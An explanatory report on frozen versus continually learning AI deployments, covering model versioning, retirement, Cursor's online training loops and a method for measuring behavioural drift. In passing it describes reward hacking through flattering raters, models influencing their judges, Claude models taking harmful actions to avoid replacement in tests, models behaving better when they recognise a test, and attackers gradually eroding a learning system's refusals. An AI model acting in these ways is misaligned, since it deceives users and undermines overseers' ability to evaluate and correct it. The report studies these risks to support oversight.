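# Will the AI systems that people oversee be frozen or keep learning after release?

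## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to be frozen or to keep learning?

Companies that build large AI models usually finish training a model before they release it. In this approach, called frozen deployment, the model stays the same until its developer replaces it with a new version. The alternative is continual learning, in which a system's own experience during deployment changes it lastingly, roughly as a new employee gets better at a job by doing it. The difference matters most to the people who have to judge and correct these systems, because test results for a frozen model still apply three months later, while those for a learning model may not.

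### From training to release

A large AI model is a neural network, which computes its output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. The same weights produce both a model's skill at programming and its habit of refusing to help with a bomb.

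The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad base of information. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Next, they build the model into a system by adding a chat window, filters, web access and other software (GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with models inside it). Finally, they deploy, monitor and update the system, which can change even when the model inside it does not.

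Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Inference reads the model's weights but doesn't change them, so a model can answer a billion questions without learning from any of them. Learning from them requires additional mechanisms.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the usual sequence in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means leaving the model's weights unchanged, and the last two steps depend on it. The developer picks a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Evaluators test that copy and customers get the same copy, so the test results apply to what the customers use.

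The essay uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, as its running example. In the frozen case, programmers use the first CodeBot for months while its developers collect feedback. The developers then train, test and release a second version. In the learning case, CodeBot's weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so after six months the programmers are using a model that no evaluator has tested.

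### Where the change is kept

When people say that a chatbot "learns" about them, they could be describing any of several processes. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts these processes into three levels by where the adaptation takes place.

The shortest-lived level is adaptation within a session. A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces its next output. If a user mentions being vegetarian in the first message, the recipes ten messages later will still leave out meat, because the first message is still in the window. Nothing carries over once the session ends, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains to legal readers in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*.

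Adaptation in an external store lasts longer. The system writes notes, files or records (called "stored memory" from here on) and reads them in later sessions. A chatbot with a memory feature might save the line "user is vegetarian", and the surrounding software can put that line into the context window a month later. This changes the model's input but not its weights.

At the last level, the weights themselves change. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a research system for training AI agents through use, a small language model does tasks for simulated users, one task per session. One user is a student who wants homework that doesn't look like an AI's work. The student doesn't mention this in the opening message and only complains afterwards. The researchers count the preference as learned once the model's first answer suits the student in three consecutive sessions.

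A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let x be the user's input and y the output. Let c stand for the earlier contents of the context window, m for the external store and θ for the weights, with a subscript t for time. The system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on all of these:

y ~ p( · | x, cₜ, mₜ, θₜ)

| Where the system adapts | Context c | Store m | Weights θ |
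|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | always empty | none | constant, θ₀ |
| Within a session | grows each turn, then resets | none | constant, θ₀ |
| In an external store | grows each turn, then resets | changes and persists | constant, θ₀ |
| In the weights | grows each turn, then resets | optional | change and persist, θₜ |

In the top row, the distribution depends only on x. Two users who ask the same question may get different wordings, since models choose their words partly by chance, but the odds of each wording are the same for both users, whenever they ask. Further down the table, the odds also depend on what has happened to the system since its release.

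Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word "frozen" only for the top row. They group everything that can change into one internal state, z, and call a system frozen only if z never moves from its starting value. By that standard, a chatbot that takes account of the previous message is already learning. Below, we use the word in its looser, ordinary sense, so a deployment is frozen if θ stays constant until a new version replaces it. Continual learning must outlast the session, which excludes adaptation in the context window. A chatbot with constant weights and a growing memory file can then be called both frozen and learning, as long as one specifies that the weights are frozen and the stored memory is learning.

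How hard a mistake is to undo depends on where the system stores what it learned. If it picks up something harmful from a stored document, someone can delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. That is a little too bleak if the developer has kept older checkpoints and can restore one, though the restored system would lack everything useful it had learned since then.

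Stored memory and weight updates can each be separate for each user or shared by all users. If users share the same weights, one user's conversations can change the answers that strangers get. Separate weights confine this effect to one user, but they leave far more to inspect because there would be at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend points out.

### A scale between frozen and learning

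Even when each version of a model is frozen, developers gather feedback on it and train the next version on that feedback. Experience from live use can therefore eventually affect the weights of later versions, with people selecting the data and testing the result in between. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count such releases as continual learning because they lack continuous, autonomous adaptation. But if the developer shortens the gap between versions and automates the data selection, it is hard to say when the system stops being frozen. Frozen deployment and continual learning are better treated as ends of a scale, and a system's position on it depends on three things.

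One of them is the update interval, the time between one served set of weights and the next. Suppose that a thorough outside evaluation takes two weeks and starts on the day of release. (The two weeks are only for illustration.)

| Update interval | Sets of weights served in a year | Replacements during a two-week evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0 |
| One week | 52 | 2 |
| Five hours | about 1,750 | about 67 |
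| One conversation | as many as there are conversations | as many as there are conversations in two weeks |

A system released yearly is plainly frozen. An evaluators' report finished in mid-January, for example, applies until December. A system released weekly is still frozen in the sense that its weights don't change for seven days, but by the time the report is ready, it describes the version before last. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor retrains a coding model on its users' responses as often as every five hours. Each version is frozen for those few hours, while the service as a whole learns from use. *OpenClaw-RL* is near the continuous-learning end of the range, where the system may change between one conversation and the next and the word "version" is of little use.

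Continual learning requires training on material from the system's own use, so the time between updates does not alone determine whether a system is frozen or keeps learning. If a company released new weights every week but trained them only on textbooks, each release would still be a frozen deployment.

Systems that keep learning also differ in how far updates can move them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on language-model agents, calls updates unbounded when the system can end up arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Let the drift Dₜ be some measure of the distance between the system's behaviour at time t and the tested version's behaviour. Updates are bounded if there is a ceiling B such that Dₜ ≤ B for as long as the system runs.

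The ceiling has to apply to the total change. If each update can move the system by at most δ, n updates in the same direction can move it by nδ, and a system updated every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates in a year. A yearly release may also differ enormously from its predecessor, but overseers can manage that more easily because the whole change happens at once and they can test the new version before anyone uses it. Choosing a good measure for D is also difficult, because two sets of weights may differ in millions of small ways and behave almost identically, or differ slightly and behave differently on exactly the requests that matter.

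The last consideration is whether people can read what the system has learned. They can read a memory file in plain English, but no one can interpret changes spread over a great many weights by looking at them. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series, says the pattern to aim for is roughly that of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which keeps its lasting memories in natural language, has to take a visible step to write a new one, and lets people edit them.

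Between these ends, the post distinguishes several properties that need not go together. A memory may be text or lists of numbers. How the system finds a relevant memory may be clear or unclear. The memory may or may not be separable from the main model. The system may reason about a retrieved memory in words or use it without any visible trace. A store of readable notes therefore gives less assurance than it seems to if nobody can tell which notes affected a given answer.

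These properties vary independently to some extent. One system could rewrite its notes after every conversation and remain easy to inspect, while another could change its weights once a week in ways that nobody can follow. Both posts describe updates that are both unbounded and unreadable as the worst case. Frequent updates make the problem worse because they leave little time to notice it.

### Overseers, weaker parties and manipulation

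An overseer is anyone who must judge a system and correct it. Overseers include the developer's staff, outside evaluators such as government AI institutes, and ordinary users when they rate an answer or send it back. Increasingly, the overseer is another AI model, often a weaker one that people have more reason to trust, which checks more outputs than any human staff could read.

Many overseers are therefore weaker than the systems they oversee, meaning less capable at the task in question. For example, an evaluator may have to judge a proof they could not have found. Attackers are often weaker too. Someone who cannot write malicious software may try different phrasings until a coding model writes it for them. The phrasing that works is an exploit, meaning an input or strategy that reliably makes the system fail. Exploit search is looking for exploits by repeated trial, either by hand or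 by training a program to do it.

"Weaker party" can therefore mean an attacker or an overseer, and the same person using the same method could be either. The attacker keeps the exploit and uses it, while the overseer reports it to the developer, who may block it or train against it. Anything about deployment that makes exploits easier to find helps both. For example, if a model stays unchanged for a year, both have a year to try exploits on the same model. Showing which of them gains more requires a further argument.

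"Manipulation" also has two senses, which run in opposite directions. In one, outsiders shape what the system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends a learning system a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring, each of which slightly shifts its willingness to refuse. No single request would trigger a filter. If the system has fixed weights and no stored memory, the requests' effect ends with the session, unless the developer later trains a new version on the conversations.

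In the other sense, the system shapes its overseers' judgement. Suppose a developer updates a model on its users' ratings, and users rate confident, agreeable answers above correct ones. Each update then makes the model more confident and agreeable. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, and it can happen without the system intending it. A more capable system might also influence its judges on purpose, to pursue some further goal. Either way, the ratings stop being good evidence of quality, and an overseer who relies on them will be slow to notice. A frozen model can also flatter people, but it cannot learn from their reactions to do it better, though a successor might.

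Some harmful changes involve neither kind of manipulation. In one of the CodeBot scenarios from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, security professionals object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason for asking. CodeBot learns from thousands of these exchanges that an objection usually comes from someone honest, and it refuses less and less. Nobody intends this, and the developer receives no complaints because each step looks like good service to the user who prompted it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study the whole sequence of changes a learning system may go through, as well as the version first released.

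## How are frontier models versioned and updated today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly release frozen models and give each successor a new name. Other companies' software reaches these models through an API (application programming interface), and every request includes a model name, such as claude-opus-5 or gpt-6.2-sol. Some names refer to a snapshot, a saved copy of the weights that stays the same. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot without the customer changing anything.

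Among Anthropic's older model names, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 referred to a snapshot and included its date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates with its Claude 4.6 generation. Each of the new names is still a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, though the lack of a date led some customers to think they were all aliases. The company promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and it releases any improved version under a new name.

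OpenAI uses both fixed names and aliases that it can point to new versions. According to its *Changelog*, in January 2026 it moved gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for a small voice model, to a snapshot from December 2025. Customers who preferred the old version could still request it by its October date. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model that paying users get in ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed it to a new snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or about every 41 days. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial software, but people who use ChatGPT itself have no fixed name that would let them keep an old version. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, also reached them under an unchanged name.

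Some people on social media say that labs serve checkpoints of models that are still in training, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI says only that it will regularly update the snapshot behind chat-latest, which is equally consistent with a series of checkpoints from one training run and with separately trained models.

Google promises less than Anthropic. A "stable" name points to one specific model, but Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". It may withdraw a "preview" model with two weeks' notice, and an "experimental" one may change or disappear at any time. Names ending in "latest" are aliases that Google switches with every new release, giving two weeks' warning by email if the switch could break customers' software. For example, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

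### Retirement, rerouting and preservation

Customers can keep using a snapshot only while someone serves it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Once it retires, requests to it fail. The Claude models that retired in 2026 had lasted between one and a little over two years, counting from the dates in their names. Several generations are therefore available at the same time. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 models as active, and a customer who had chosen Opus 4.6 in February could still use the same weights, four Opus releases later.

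OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image generators. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. It gave GPT-5 the full six months. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That three months' notice is half the stated minimum, unless OpenAI counts the two models as specialised variants. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that the required notice was missing.

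Google sometimes keeps an old model name working but sends requests for it to a different model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists later cases. On 1 December Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it had said in September that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, are due to go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

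On Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead of being rerouted, according to the platform's *model versions* page. The customer's product may stop working, but the customer learns that the model is gone. With rerouting, the product keeps running, and anyone who relies on old test results has to read the release notes to find out that those results no longer apply.

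In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gives several reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, but does not commit to acting on them.

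Preserved weights are useful to overseers because measuring a change requires both the old version and the new one. But outsiders can use them only if Anthropic serves the models, and it says the cost of doing so grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. So far, Anthropic has made one notable exception to ending access when a model retires. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model retired on 5 January 2026 but stayed available to paying users of the Claude app, and through the API on request. The company has not promised the same for other models.

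Keeping every version is also much easier when models are frozen at release. Anthropic released fewer than 20 models in 2026, while a service that updates every five hours would produce 20 sets of weights in less than a week.

### The release calendar for 2026

The table covers the main general-purpose model lines from mid-2026 to early December. OpenAI's and Google's release dates come from their release notes. Anthropic's are inferred from its retirement list, which gives the earliest date each model might retire. That date appears to be exactly a year after release, so the table subtracts a year. This method puts the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the same day Anthropic deprecated an earlier preview of Mythos, which is some evidence that the method works.

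| Product line | Releases | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | GPT-6 (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 (17 Nov) | 75 | 75 |
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 (29 Sep), GPT-6.2 (17 Nov) | 75, 7, 49 | 49 |
| OpenAI Terra | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6.1 (26 Oct) | 109 | 109 |
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 (22 Sep) | 75 | 75 |
| Anthropic Fable and Mythos | 5 (9 Jun), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
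| Anthropic Opus | 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 57, 60 | 58.5 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 90 | 90 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 5.5 (7 Oct) | 357 since Haiku 4.5 | 357 |
| Google Flash | 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug), 3.8 (2 Sep) | 63, 23, 20 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 4, most capable model | Argon (13 Oct), Carbon (10 Nov) | 28 | 28 |

Google also released two cheaper Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. The median of the 16 gaps in the table is 66 days.

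At that pace, an outside evaluation that takes two weeks is finished well before the next version appears. Some releases come much closer together. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only a week after GPT-6 Sol. But a report on the old model can still be useful after a new release, because customers may go on using the old model for months. The number of models to test is then a bigger problem for evaluators than the disappearance of the model they tested.

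### How behaviour changes when the weights do not

Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights and configuration fixed, but some of the software around the model can still change. Anthropic names three such parts: the router, which directs each request to a server; the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous material; and the sampling logic, which picks each next word using the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic says changes to these parts occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and are the most likely cause if a previously stable snapshot starts to behave differently.

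Customers are losing control of temperature, a sampling setting that determines how often the system picks less probable words. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, Google deprecated it in July, and OpenAI does not let customers change it for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator repeating an old test on these models can no longer set the temperature.

The system prompt, instructions that the software places ahead of the user's messages, can matter more. It is part of the context c in the notation of the first section, so a company can rewrite it overnight and get different answers from the same weights. If a chat app and an API customer use the same snapshot with entirely different system prompts, a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

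Safety filters can change what users receive even when the model's own output stays the same. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks some of the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made such a monitor stricter, it would interrupt users more often, and if OpenAI loosened it, users could
 see behaviour that did not appear when the whole system was tested earlier.

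Companies also update released models to fix bugs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, including the screenshots they rely on to operate a computer. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It had fixed a similar but smaller bug in GPT-5.4 in March. In January it had corrected an image model that edited pictures at high fidelity even when customers had explicitly asked for low fidelity.

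A test of GPT-6 Sol on 23 September would therefore have measured the service fairly but underestimated the model. Such an underestimate could be dangerous when testing for harmful abilities, because a model that seems unable to operate a computer may become able to once someone repairs the encoder.

### Measuring change under one name

The best-known early study of such changes, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that they also measured how often a single version's answer changed when it was asked the same question again, finding rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a figure, nobody can tell how much of a difference between two versions is due to randomness.

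A difference in test scores that is larger than chance still needs interpretation. Suppose a test runs a model's code exactly as printed, and an update makes the model add a line of explanation above the code. The program will fail to run and the score will collapse, although the code itself is as good as before. The change in behaviour is real and may well break a customer's software, but it does not show that the model has become worse at programming.

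Kaplan also describes a newer study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan objects that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%, for example, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

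Kaplan's own method borrows from the way laboratories check a weighing scale. It starts with a question that is meant to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Another model rewrites the question in six ways, and each version is called a probe. There are 30 questions (180 probes) on whether a model declines resources and powers that its task doesn't require, 30 more on whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 plainly harmful requests that it ought to refuse. A separate AI model sorts the answers into aligned and not aligned. Drift is then a simple difference, in percentage points:

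drift = share of aligned answers after the change − share of aligned answers before it

To test the scale's consistency, Kaplan ran every probe twice on each model. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, but the measured difference on the questions about resources and powers averaged 0.6 points. The smallest drift that the method will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 points for the steadiest model and 6.5 to 11 points for the others. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

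Kaplan then produced drift of known strength, much as one might test a scale with a 100-gram weight. Kaplan trained copies of two small, publicly downloadable models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Each copy was compared with one trained only on correct answers, so any difference had to come from the harmful content rather than the extra training itself. The extra training also had an effect, since in an exploratory comparison, the Llama copy trained only on correct answers had a refusal rate for harmful requests 19 points lower than the original model's.

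A single overall score would have hidden the damage. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the copy trained only on harmful advice showed a fall of just 2.6 points in its overall share of aligned answers, which is within the noise. But its share fell by about 18 points on resources and powers and by about 16 on oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan had picked out these two dispositions after seeing the results, so the main experiments used new questions for both. The fall on resources and powers was smaller in those experiments, at 12 points, but clear.

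That figure comes from Qwen working in its usual way, in which it writes out some reasoning before it answers. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave very different results:

| Share of harmful advice in training | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

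When 75% of the training data was harmful advice, a tester who left the reasoning on would have passed the model. If an operator had later switched the reasoning off to save money, the model would have given aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the reference copy. In a separate run with the same share of harmful advice, just 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut the drift from 21 points to 5. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model was not using its reasoning to cover up bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect again.

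The method should suit weaker overseers, because the AI judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it judges. If the judge makes the same errors before and after a change, those errors cancel out in the comparison. The method fails if the judge can't detect any of the change, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test.

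Kaplan did not try the method on any provider's real updates, and results from two models of this size are weak evidence about the largest ones. Kaplan advises testing with reasoning both on and off, but OpenAI offers no way to switch it off in GPT-6 Astra. Outside evaluators therefore cannot look for hidden drift by switching reasoning off, though customers also cannot expose it that way by accident.

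## Which systems already learn from live use, and what have developers announced?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, has retrained models on its users' responses several times a day, while the largest developers release frozen versions a few weeks or months apart. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and its Composer model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Cursor has described both training loops in unusual detail, though neither model is a general-purpose flagship like GPT-6 or Claude Opus.

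### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The user either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or carries on without it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor turns these responses into a reward, a number that training tries to increase. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If q is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

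0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

This is positive only when q is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and otherwise showing nothing. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and training then makes the well-rewarded choices more likely. Let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ makes suggestion a when the user's code is in state s, and let R(s, a) be the reward. The change in the weights that raises the average reward J fastest is

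∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ], with a drawn from π( · | s, θ)

The term ∇ log π points towards weights that raise the probability of suggestion a, and E is the average over many suggestions. Cursor can estimate this average from the suggestions users saw and which ones they accepted. But the formula works only if the suggestions come from the same model that Cursor is about to change. Engineers call such data on-policy.

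Suppose, for example, that Tab shows an annoying suggestion in half the cases where it could, and one update cuts this to 5%. In data collected before the update, the suggestion still appears in half the cases. If Cursor trained on that data again without correcting for its age, the training would discourage the suggestion ten times as strongly as the formula calls for, and might suppress useful suggestions that resemble it.

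Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can compute the next update. With Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they didn't want.

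### A new Composer every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents in simulations of a programmer's working environment. In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on live use avoids the problem because the people are real. One cycle goes like this:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
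2. Software in the editor records how they respond, typically within an hour of an edit.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. Its training software calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
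6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. The reward is still noisy, and Cursor needs very large batches to make progress.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, serving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor didn't publish error margins or say how many cycles produced them. The first two figures also measure users' behavior rather than whether the code was correct, since an edit with an unnoticed bug stays in the code too. Still, the gains come from real work, and Cursor achieved them on a model it had already trained by ordinary methods.

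The five-hour cycle is possible because users respond so quickly. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging finished work. Longer tasks may well slow the cycle, since an agent that spends two days on a task can't be rewarded for the result within five hours. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. If it trained each one separately, the number of checkpoints to test would multiply.

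### Continual learning or very fast versioning?

By most definitions, Cursor's loop counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, applies the term to any agent that uses its interactions and the feedback on them to update its weights, its stored state or both. Composer's weights change during deployment, the changes last, and they result from people's use of Composer.

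But this is very different from how an employee learns on the job. If a programmer corrects the model at ten in the morning, its weights may well be exactly the same at eleven. The afternoon's version may have trained on the correction, but in a batch of billions of tokens, where even a session of a million tokens would make up less than a tenth of a percent. So the model learns what Cursor's users as a whole tend to accept, and this programmer may have to make the same correction the next day.

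People also keep a good deal of control. Cursor's engineers decide what counts as a reward, and they changed it when Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. They can also hold back a checkpoint that fails its tests. The loop falls short of the continuous, autonomous adaptation that Pacchiardi and colleagues require, and "very fast versioning" better describes how it works. The distinction matters little in practice to an outside overseer, because no outside evaluation is likely to finish within five hours. The only checks on a given version are those Cursor can automate, and CursorBench is the only one that Jackson and colleagues name.

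### Has any flagship model followed?

Among flagship models, Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest to learning from live use. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, reports that Musk opened the public beta on 17 February 2026 and promised weekly improvements based on real-world use and feedback. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests before the next release. That cycle would be about 34 times as long as Cursor's.

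The evidence is thin, though. BestHub's *Grok 4.20 Returns* notes that xAI released the model without an official blog post, and these reports do not establish that the weekly updates changed the model's weights. Some could have been new system prompts. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) dates the second beta to 3 March, two weeks after the first, and says that Musk was still describing weekly upgrades on 18 March.

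Musk's company, now SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor, so it owns both a flagship model and a working system for training on users every few hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the company's next model, Grok 4.5, was "trained alongside Cursor". But SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July as another named model, and Axios does not report that the model's weights go on changing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also kept to named releases. By early December, none had publicly said that it trains a flagship model's weights on user interactions between releases.

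### What developers say they are working on

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that Anthropic's agents did not learn continuously, and that their fixed weights made alignment easier because every copy was, in effect, the same person. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that it was necessary and suggested that developers might make AI safe partly by doing without it. He thought an international agreement to do without it was at least worth considering, though he remained doubtful about the idea.

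On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 February, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. This is compatible with what he told Douthat, because a company can develop a technique and still be willing to give it up if its competitors do the same. But Amodei did not commit to holding back in the Douthat interview, and the work he described to Patel was already under way.

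Patel challenged Amodei to explain how an AI could replace a video editor, who spends months learning a client's tastes. Amodei answered that an AI able to use a computer could look through the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and could question the staff. Programming agents already do something similar when they read a company's code at once, while a new employee might take six months to learn it. A context window of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Patel replied that programming is a special case because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written in the code.

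Amodei and Patel disagree about how much of a job can be learned by reading about it. Amodei named longer context windows as one way to solve continual learning. If he is right, they could do most of what people want from it while the weights stay frozen, and Anthropic could announce that it had "solved" continual learning without changing any weights after release. Patel objected that windows had hardly grown in about two years and that models get worse when the window is very full. Amodei attributed this to engineering, since developers have to train models on longer texts and fit those texts in the chips' memory when serving the models.

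OpenAI's public statements are vaguer. At a 2025 event, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to help build a "personal AGI" with access to a person's tools and services (CEOInterviews, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. Such an assistant would need to know its user well, but it could keep that knowledge in stored memory.

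Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on a podcast in March 2026, calling continual learning "the thing that we're building", according to his profile on CEOInterviews. The profile is a second-hand summary, with no date for continual learning and no detail on whether it would change the model's weights. At the 2025 event, OpenAI did set deadlines for other goals: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

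Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, appeared on Patel's podcast in November 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he agreed with Patel about the lack of continual learning, which Patel had called a major obstacle to general intelligence. His view of today's models is little evidence of what his company will release.

Some smaller ventures are more specific about the weights. The founders of the start-up Engram want to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, they say in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,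 and How to Start It Again*. Engram's aim could become a product fairly soon, but the 20-watt target seems more like a hope, since many light bulbs use more power than that.

### How the forecasts have fared

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. In August 2025, Amodei had said that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed.

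| Forecast | Falls due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
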